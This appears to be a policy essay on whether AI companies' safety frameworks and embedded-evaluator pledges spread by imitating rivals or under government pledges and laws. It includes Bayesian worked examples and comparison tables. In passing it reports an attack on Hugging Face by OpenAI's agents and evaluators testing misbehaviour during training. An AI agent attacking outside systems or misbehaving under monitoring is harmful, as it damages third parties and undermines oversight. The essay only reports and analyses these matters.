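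| xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | 17 | The same | Solicited pledge |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | 17 | The same | Solicited pledge |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | February 2025 | 17 | The same | Solicited pledge |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | About 17 | Joined the Seoul commitments after the summit | Solicited pledge |

Williams and Freund also count eleven companies that published a safety framework after Anthropic. Of the eleven in the table, three could have acted mainly because of a rival, eight had promised governments a framework, and none was legally required to publish one.

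After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the median company took 17 months to publish its own safety framework. Only OpenAI did so within a few months, although Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that the other companies all had.

Imitation alone does not easily explain why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published safety frameworks in February 2025. They had been able to read Anthropic's policy since 2023 and could have copied it at any time, but they published within days of each other, when a deadline fell due. Rivalry may still have helped make the deadline effective, since no company would have wanted to be the only one to arrive in Paris without a framework.

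### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do so, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

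This is recognisably the if-then structure of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may well have influenced Amazon's framework or Cohere's. If so, the influence passed through two governments, which took up the idea and then asked companies to adopt it. Like the other pledges that governments have solicited, this fits neither sense of "race to the top".

Ten of the 16 original signatories appear in the table. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made the same promise with the same deadline. A looser definition of a framework might add some of them to the table. Still, the public promise to two governments seems to have pushed companies already competing at or near the frontier much more strongly than the rest. None of these companies would have lost permission to sell anything by breaking the promise.

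### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the idea

The case for peer influence rests mainly on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which moved before Seoul. Both had other sources for the idea.

One was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Amodei credited with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. ARC published its explanation of them about a week after Anthropic released its RSP. ARC's evaluations team, which later became the separate nonprofit METR, had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI therefore would have had direct contact with the people behind the proposal even if Anthropic had never written a policy.

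The British government also helped the frameworks spread. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK's technology secretary asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all replied in October 2023. OpenAI said it was working on what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which it published in December as its Preparedness Framework. The British request came close enough in time to Anthropic's announcement that officials may have borrowed from Anthropic, ARC, or both.

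The documents don't share the odd features that copying tends to leave. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. OpenAI instead graded its models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, and Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk. These differences suggest a shared idea rather than direct copying, but the evidence is weak because a large company would probably rename a rival's scheme before using it.

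Some evidence does suggest that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. Amodei says that employees of other companies used the RSP to push for something similar where they worked, and OpenAI published its policy three months after the RSP, soon enough for this pressure to have mattered. Probably OpenAI would have published some such policy anyway, and Anthropic's example led it to publish sooner or say more, though nobody has shown how much sooner.

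That leaves Magic as the only follower that published without a known prior government request. It is a small company, and it too could have worked from ARC's proposal.

### When the law arrived

Legal requirements do not explain the first adoptions, because they all took effect later. The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties, including by writing a framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

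Some frameworks marked "solicited pledge" may have been early compliance with the EU's AI Act. The EU had already passed the Act when the February 2025 group published, and companies that followed EU policy knew roughly what to expect.

Since 2026, SB 53 has required the developers it covers to have a safety framework, so having one is no longer evidence that a voluntary norm is holding. Promises that go beyond a company's legal duties can still be evidence of one. These are easier to identify at Anthropic than at most companies because it keeps its compliance framework separate from its RSP.

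Imitation can be hard to separate from legal compliance. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and they give the company's reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains such decisions in a structured way, and they hope others will copy the practice. They also note that the reports contain broadly what companies are already expected to send to regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. If OpenAI or Google started publishing something similar in 2027, the law would be at least part of the reason.

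### How much the frameworks contain

A count of frameworks doesn't show how strong each one is. When the Seoul commitments came out, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written down thresholds of any kind, and each company's promise was looser than the one before it. Anthropic, which went first, said it would have specified safeguards ready before a model reached its next threshold, or pause until they were. OpenAI, which went second, said it would bring the risk down to an acceptable level by means it did not specify, with a pause as a last resort. Google DeepMind, which went third, said it would make a plan once it saw warning signs.

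Two studies have tried to measure companies' conduct more broadly. In one, from 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators and only public evidence to score the 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments the White House coordinated in 2023 and 2024. Scores ranged from 13% to OpenAI's 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

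Companies may keep good security without describing it in public, so a zero for security does not necessarily mean neglect. But all 16 companies had made the same promises to the same government. If their scores can still differ by 70 percentage points, the number of signatures is a poor measure of what companies do.

The second study is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied largely on public material, and four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey.

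The reviewers are hard to call neutral. Several are well known for their worries about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models openly. The low marks for everyone therefore depend partly on how strict these reviewers were. The comparisons between companies are more useful, especially xAI's result, because it failed despite having had a framework since February 2025, though at first only in draft.

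The index also ranks companies, and Meta climbed from sixth to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta's climb can't show a race to the top, because a ranking only compares companies with each other, and a company can rise even if all of them are getting worse.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so has an interest in believing the survey works, told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that more than half now answer it, up from almost none at first. If he is right, reputational pressure is working roughly as Amodei describes, with an outside body comparing the companies.

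### Promises that loosened

The same reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. A footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. The second version, in October 2024, made the clause much easier to invoke. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. In that case it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements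 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI may have copied that idea from Anthropic. But the order of events is no better evidence of copying when companies loosen their commitments than when they strengthen them. Here too the companies shared a source, because METR had suggested wording for such clauses. Both companies also faced the same competitors, which is reason enough to want such a clause.

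In February 2026, RSP version 3.0 went further and dropped the implied promise to pause. It changed several other things:

- Protection of model weights against theft by states, known as Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously promised it.
- Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability, where it used to look two levels ahead.
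- It replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year.
- It no longer promises a full written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher.
- It added a category for sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems, and removed radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason.
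- It added the promise to match a competitor's better safeguards.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### Karnofsky's reasons and GovAI's verdict

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic and wrote a long defence of it. The main argument is the collective action problem, and Williams and Freund summarise several others. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. The company had found even its current level of protection extremely laborious to put in place, and Karnofsky says the highest level on RAND's scale isn't possible at present. He also thinks "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

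Karnofsky says he always expected voluntary safety commitments to have their effect through government policy, and he had hoped they would build a consensus for rules. On this account, a framework that no government turns into adequate law has lost much of its purpose, and it makes sense to rewrite it as a tool for transparency. Karnofsky also says that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses, and that he would have expected any new kind of risk policy to change dramatically.

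Many people had understood the promise differently. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the pause sound more binding than it was, and say the company failed to correct that impression.

Their verdict is mixed, though they started out rather negative and became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered something in exchange. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest than to leave promises in place that nobody will follow, and because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They like the Risk Reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding.

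However, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action from a regulator, while keeping it would have signaled that the danger was real. A report in which Anthropic judges the risk too high but justifies going ahead will draw much less attention. They also say that Anthropic could have promised more by itself with little downside, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level, and that it will still mostly be assessing its own work.

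Their argument for honesty depends on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused. They say they thought a pause was unlikely, and they may be right. But if there was even a modest chance of one, Anthropic gave up something of value.

Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's starting point. Before, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with modest safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point can affect the outcome even when developers follow the same rule. Suppose two developers can each hold their safeguards at 4 or at 8 out of 10, and each simply matches the other. They will stay at 8 if both start there, but they will also stay at 4 if both start there.

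The new promise to match better safeguards has the same limit. It can raise Anthropic to the level of a rival that has gone first, at similar cost. If every developer made the same promise, as Williams and Freund would like, nothing would change unless one of them went first, as Anthropic did with its original RSP.

Williams and Freund worried in early 2026 that other companies would lower their own commitments in response to Anthropic's retreat. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that three of the biggest had done so. This does not show that Anthropic's retreat was the cause, since OpenAI had added its escape clause ten months before version 3.0 appeared.

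### Embedded evaluators

The best recent candidate for a race to the top between companies is the pledge on embedded evaluators that Amodei made on 12 September 2026 and Altman matched the same day. Other executives joined in. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter opens by welcoming the companies' calls for embedded evaluators, with links to posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

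No framework ever spread that quickly, but these were posts on social media, and the letter went on to set out what would make them meaningful. According to the letter, evaluators should have full control over what they write, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. It also recommended that companies embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with staff.

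OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Such a delay is common practice with software flaws, but OpenAI was also setting terms before it had signed with anyone.

Anthropic moved first and went further. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator around the start of October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish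 without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture details.

Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers with METR alone at the top. Groups at the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The open letter had asked for evaluators without other significant commercial ties, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

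OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR works at both companies, so its terms with each allow a fairly clean comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, plus a planned test of its monitoring |
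| **Access** | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", including model checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run |
| **Who sets priorities** | METR | METR, within the run and the agreed access |

The evaluator is the same in both columns, so METR's competence can't explain the gap. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

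The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

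OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared it was backing away from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio. People who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses either, but the published terms support their main point, that OpenAI's assessors have less access than its employees.

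Mother Jones reports that the outside team in the Hugging Face investigation, which included two people from METR, worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total that summer, before Amodei's essay. OpenAI therefore did not get the idea of letting evaluators into the building from Anthropic in September. The new elements were the length of the stays, the number of organisations, and the phrase "employee-like access", which OpenAI has not yet provided.

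By the end of November, Anthropic had one evaluator on roughly the terms it had promised and others on weaker terms. OpenAI had four evaluators on terms well short of its promise. One company led another to make a public commitment, and probably to do somewhat more than it otherwise would have. But the second company did less than the first, as had happened with the frameworks in 2024.

### What the White House Accord changed

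Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after the pledge and before the agreements. Under a clause quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), outside auditors and evaluators are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring are operating as intended. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

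The accord spread the practice more widely than the September posts could. It binds both Meta and Nvidia, at least morally, and the open letter cites no post by either company's chief executive.

But the accord calls for less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A two-week visit from an accounting firm to check that the monitoring software is switched on could arguably satisfy it. A company uncomfortable with employee-like access can now cite this easier promise, and OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord. The government's pledge may have taken some pressure off OpenAI to keep the stronger one it had made to match Anthropic.

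The accord also makes the evidence harder to interpret, even for Anthropic, whose October announcement cites both its own commitment and the accord. Altman's promise and OpenAI's published principles came in the 17 days between Amodei's essay and the signing, and they are the clearest evidence of one company influencing another. Everything since then could also be a response to the accord. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says that Anthropic committed to evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally" and that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but it does not claim that the first led to the second.

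The essay also proposes federal legislation based on five principles, one of which is embedded evaluators. If Congress passed it, rivals would admit evaluators because the law required it, and the voluntary period would have lasted a few months.

Until then, Microsoft is the most useful company to watch. Nadella spoke in favor of embedded evaluators in September, but Microsoft did not sign the accord. If it gives outsiders something like Anthropic's terms without a law or a White House promise behind it, the most likely reason will be its rivals' example. Evidence from Google and xAI will be harder to interpret because both signed. It will depend on whether they stop at the auditor the accord requires or also give the access that Hassabis and Musk seemed to endorse.

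## How merging the two meanings overstates the evidence for voluntary adoption

An argument for relying on AI companies to improve each other's safety might go like this:

1. Researchers have documented races to the top.
2. AI safety frameworks have spread in a race to the top.
3. So one company's voluntary example raises its rivals' safety standards.

A reader who knows that trade scholars have found races to the top, and who hears AI companies talk about being in one, can conclude without noticing the steps that the trade research is evidence of voluntary adoption by AI companies, even though few people would make that argument explicitly.

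The best-documented races to the top are between governments, such as those that tightened their car emission rules when their carmakers exported to stricter countries. In the claim about safety frameworks, the phrase refers to firms that follow another firm without being legally required to. Using evidence about the first kind of race to support a claim about the second is equivocation, which leaves the conclusion unsupported even if each premise is true in its own sense.

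The argument also runs into trouble if the phrase keeps one meaning throughout.

| Meaning throughout | Have researchers documented it? | Have safety frameworks spread this way? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments tighten rules because of trade or market access | Yes, mainly for cars | Several governments now require frameworks, but nobody has shown that trade was the reason | No, because the evidence is about governments |
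| Firms match a rival without legal compulsion | Only in part, since Responsible Care members improved no faster than other firms and ISO 14001 spread largely through customers | This is the point in dispute | Yes, but it is only as strong as the evidence about firms |

People who merge the two meanings can overrate the evidence for voluntary adoption. They can treat findings about markets that governments control as evidence of what companies do voluntarily, count a law and companies' compliance with it as separate pieces of evidence, or assume that companies are copying each other when they are responding to the same pressure.

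### Borrowed findings

The firm with two markets, described earlier, earned 1,400 by meeting the strict standard everywhere and 1,000 by leaving the strict market. Suppose instead that the strict market had no legal rule and its customers merely preferred the strict product. If the firm ignored the standard, it would make 10 on every unit it still sold, so it would earn 2,000 minus 10 for each customer it lost. It would therefore comply only if it would otherwise lose more than 60 of its 100 customers there, whereas a legal ban on the non-compliant product would make it lose all 100.

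Carmakers comply with regulations to keep access to a whole market, but that doesn't show that AI companies will follow a competitor's example to keep a few customers. Anthropic can't stop OpenAI from selling its products, so Anthropic's example can work only through staff, customers and reputation. We can estimate the strength of those influences only from cases where companies faced no other pressure.

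Customers may even discourage strict safeguards. On 21 October 2026, Dario Amodei defended the race to the top on X against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over its leaked federal bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to make biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, which Amodei said rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. He had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but if he is right, strictness on biology loses Anthropic sales, whereas a carmaker that meets California's rules gains access to California.

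Races between governments do not always raise standards either. *AI regulation*, a scholarly analysis of competition between jurisdictions, describes a game in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules and may share the gains with governments that keep their rules lax. In this analysis, the game can end with many local regimes, international harmonisation, fragmentation, or one jurisdiction imposing its rules on the rest, as in the Brussels effect. Citing only the Brussels effect leaves out the other three outcomes.

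### Counting a law twice

Suppose a legislator reads Anthropic's policy and writes a law requiring every large developer to publish something similar. Five developers that had no framework then publish one. Someone measuring the influence of Anthropic's example might count the law and each of the five frameworks as separate successes. But the five developers were obeying the law, and would have done so whoever inspired it. The count should include only Anthropic's influence on the legislator.

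California's SB 53 makes it easy to overstate voluntary adoption. In a simple count, a company that published its first framework in 2026 to comply with the law would look the same as one that had copied Anthropic in 2023.

Signatures can inflate the count too. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The report adds that the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Each signatory promised to publish a framework, so signing and then publishing should count as one adoption. Adding the 20 signatures to the 11 later frameworks would count several companies twice.

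The California, New York and Illinois laws aren't independent of each other, so they are weaker evidence that developers should publish frameworks than three separate decisions would be. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states align their safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard. Terms.Law (2026), a legal website, reports that OpenAI pressed New York's governor to align the state's bill with California's instead of going further.

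Anthropic prefers a ratchet, in which each state can demand more than the last. Both companies backed the Illinois law, which requires outside audits. The three laws therefore resemble each other partly because the same companies lobbied for them, so each should not be counted as a separate endorsement of Anthropic's policy. If a later state does demand more, that would be a race to the top in the jurisdictional sense only if trade between the states, rather than lobbying, explained it.

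### Copying and common causes

Two firms that ignore each other can still seem to copy each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers come to expect regulation. If they do, each firm has an 80% chance of publishing a framework, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Each firm then publishes half the time overall, but firm B publishes 68% of the time when firm A has published and only 32% of the time when A hasn't.

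Someone who didn't know about the expected regulation would think B was following A, but the pattern disappears once we separate the cases. When both firms expect regulation, B publishes 80% of the time whether or not A does.

The obvious common causes of the real frameworks are the British request before the Bletchley summit, the deadline that followed the Seoul summit, and ARC's advice, which was available to everyone. Expected regulation is another possible cause, but it is harder to observe. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, while California was considering SB 1047. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told GZERO Media (2024) that the agreements were a "very standard response to expected regulation" and that it is "always tough to know how voluntary any of this is".

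Dubach (2026) makes the same objection about the frameworks in *Two Anthropics*. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's, but he thinks the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. This is possible, though in 2023 that pressure consisted mostly of requests and expectations.

Even the pledges on embedded evaluators in September 2026 had a common cause. Amodei attributed his new caution to AI's ability to improve itself and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Three days before his essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears about existential risk. These events worried the whole industry, which helps explain why several executives spoke out that weekend.

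They don't explain why Sam Altman promised specifically what Amodei had proposed. Demis Hassabis's reply is easier to explain by the shared shock, because he wrote only that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. He could have said that to anyone who wanted more caution.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own policy

When Anthropic reviewed its RSP in February 2026, it discussed voluntary frameworks and laws together, in one item of a list of the policy's successes. This makes the review an obvious place to look for a confusion between the two meanings. Anthropic claimed four things there:

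- The RSP "did encourage" other companies to adopt "somewhat similar standards". As support, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.
- Some companies have introduced classifiers against bioweapons that resemble Anthropic's.
- The principles behind the voluntary standards, including the RSP's, have helped to inform early AI policy.
- Governments have started to require frameworks, for example through SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act.

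Only the claim about encouragement concerns the effect of Anthropic's example on its rivals, and the support for it is weak. The only evidence is that they acted after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind took eight months to do so. Anthropic also doesn't mention the British request. The claim is still probably true of OpenAI to some degree, for the reasons given earlier.

The bioweapon classifiers might be better evidence than the frameworks. A classifier costs money to run and annoys some customers, so a company is less likely to add one just for show. SB 53 also leaves developers free to decide how they implement their safeguards. But Anthropic says only that the classifiers are similar, and other companies' models may have become dangerous enough to need them at around the same time.

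Anthropic makes modest claims about the laws. It does not say that the RSP caused them. It calls them requirements and says that it meets them through public documents such as its separate compliance framework, so it is not presenting legal compliance as voluntary adoption. It also does not cite research on trade or claim that governments copied each other for commercial reasons. Reporting on company policies and laws together is reasonable, since Anthropic had hoped to influence both.

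The review misleads mainly through its layout. Anthropic ends the item by saying that encouraging "these kinds of rigorous transparency frameworks for the industry" was exactly what the RSP was meant to do. That sentence covers both the companies' own policies and the documents that laws now require, so a hurried reader could take three laws as further proof that rivals followed Anthropic. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the review that its capability thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, and that governments have moved slowly on safety.

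The CSIS report supports the claim that company practice informed the laws. It compares six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine require a framework, some form of publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce risks. CSIS finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

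Legislators did more than copy Anthropic, though, whose proposal was the only one of the nine without security measures such as protection of model weights. We also can't tell from the similarity whether companies taught legislators something or stopped them from doing more. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed this requirement before the bills became law. It had met fierce opposition in New York.

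Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* similarly says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code were built around voluntary frameworks because passing anything required working with the industry's existing approach. If so, the RSP may have informed the laws by showing how much regulation the industry would tolerate.

Amodei has gone further than the company's review. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic often causes other companies to follow it, though he immediately added "Not always" and said that Anthropic sometimes follows them. He described the four years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in doing things two ways. That experiment may help compare how the two companies behave, but it can't show whether one copied the other, because OpenAI could read whatever Anthropic published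 and both were dealing with the same governments.

### Who merges the meanings

Sources rarely merge the two meanings clearly. Dubach's essay comes closest, although he raises the common-cause objection himself. In his optimistic scenario, developers converge on Anthropic's kind of safety practices and the race to the top works as promised. He thinks this would require firm enforcement of the EU AI Act and a US framework that gives Anthropic's published practices federal legal backing. He also suggests that one EU enforcement action could change his judgement of whether the race is happening.

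But a company that adopts a safeguard because the EU might fine it is not following Anthropic's example. Dubach may mean only that the law would complete a change that Anthropic's example had started. Even so, he would be counting legal enforcement as a success for a theory about voluntary imitation.

Amodei's November 2026 essay uses "race to the top" broadly and then narrowly. He first includes other companies adopting published safety techniques, responsible practices attracting talent and putting pressure on competitors, and public analyses of risk that improve "societal oversight". These analyses work through voters and governments. In the next paragraph, he defines the race as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them through the industry.

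A broad definition isn't a mistake in itself. It would be one if Amodei cited a law as evidence of the market-like forces, but he doesn't. His October list presented Anthropic's role in SB 53 as a costly decision that made AI safer, not as proof that rivals had copied the company.

Researchers who study the frameworks tend to be careful about their origins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that companies committed to the frameworks at Seoul and that legislation increasingly requires them. It applies the phrase "race to the bottom" to companies and doesn't attribute what they have published to a race to the top. The merged argument therefore seems to be more a mistake that readers could make than one made by a particular school of thought.

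### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much the counting matters. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

One hypothesis is that Anthropic's example was a major reason why other developers published frameworks. The alternative is that governments, shared advisers and the risks themselves would have led them to publish anyway. Suppose the odds of the first hypothesis start at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and each adoption is twice as likely under it as under the alternative. If *n* adoptions count as independent evidence, the odds become 2^*n* ÷ 4.

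Williams and Freund count eleven later adopters, which gives odds of 512 to 1. But eight of the eleven in the earlier table had already promised a government to publish. If a company that made such a promise is equally likely to publish under either hypothesis, only the other three (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) count as evidence, and the odds fall to 2 to 1.

| What counts as evidence | Calculation | Odds for peer influence | Probability |
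|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven adoptions | 2^11 ÷ 4 | 512 to 1 | 99.8% |
| The same, but the six frameworks published for the Paris deadline count as one event | 2^6 ÷ 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The three companies that had made no promise | 2^3 ÷ 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two that Anthropic names | 2^2 ÷ 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Counting SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as three more adoptions would raise the odds from 512:1 to 4,096:1.

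The eight companies that promised first may even be evidence against peer influence, because they could have copied Anthropic before any government extracted a promise and didn't. Suppose that Anthropic's example raises a company's chance of publishing unprompted from 10% to 20%. The chance that it doesn't publish then falls from 90% to 80%, so each of the eight multiplies the odds of peer influence by 8/9. Together with the three other companies, they give 2^3 × (8/9)^8 ÷ 4, which is about 0.78 to 1, or 44%.

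A reader ends up nearly certain if the eight companies are counted as having published, but slightly doubtful if the same companies are counted as having waited. The prior odds, the factor of 2 and the 10% are all invented, so none of these figures is an estimate. Even so, the total number of frameworks is a bad guide to peer influence.

### Replies to this critique

Defenders of the race to the top could accept all of this and still argue that copying by rivals was never the main point. Frameworks may matter more as prototypes for law, as Amodei suggested at Bletchley. A law also applies to companies that would never have copied a rival's framework. If the choice in 2025 was between a law built on existing frameworks and no law, the RSP may have achieved more by influencing California law than by influencing OpenAI.

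This could well be right. If so, a safety-minded company should put more effort into writing policies that legislators can use and supporting bills that bind its rivals than into winning its rivals' admiration. The evidence also has to meet the same standard. A law that resembles the RSP might have come from ARC, from the White House commitments of 2023 or from companies' objections to anything stronger. Drafts, testimony and the sponsors' explanations would help to show which.

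Another reply is that expected regulation and a rival's example can work together. Suppose designing a framework from scratch costs a company 3, and adapting a rival's costs 1. A framework is normally worth 0.5 to the company, but 2 if it expects a law. The table shows what the company gains by publishing.

| | No rival's framework to adapt | A rival's framework to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **No law expected** | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
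| **Law expected** | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

A company might publish only if it both expects a law and has a framework to adapt. Neither cause would be enough alone, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. Something like this may have happened in February 2025, when the Paris deadline gave companies a reason to publish and Anthropic's policy gave them something to work from. In that case, the eight companies are evidence of some peer influence after all, and the odds of 2 to 1 are too low. But that influence would have needed a government's help, so it wouldn't show that voluntary example is enough.

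Merging the meanings can also make the evidence look weaker than it is. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, someone who used "race to the top" for both meanings might have concluded that the race was over. But SB 53 stayed in force, and by July Illinois had advanced a law with mandatory outside audits, which California and New York had both left out. A company's retreat is evidence about voluntary promises, but it is very little evidence about whether laws are converging. Likewise, slow progress in Congress is no evidence that companies don't copy each other.

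### Patterns that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and several of these should become testable in the next few years.

| Pattern | If firms follow a rival's example | If a government or common cause drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Firms act soon after the rival, with no deadline near | Firms act together near a summit, a deadline or the start of a law |
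| Who adopts | Firms that compete with the leader for staff and customers, even where no law covers them | Firms that a government has approached or a law covers |
| What they adopt | Specific practices that go beyond legal duties and pledges | The minimum that the law or pledge describes |
| After the leader weakens its policy | Rivals weaken the voluntary parts of theirs | Legally required parts stay, and other changes follow no particular leader |
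| After a law lapses | Firms keep the practice | Firms drop it or let it decay |

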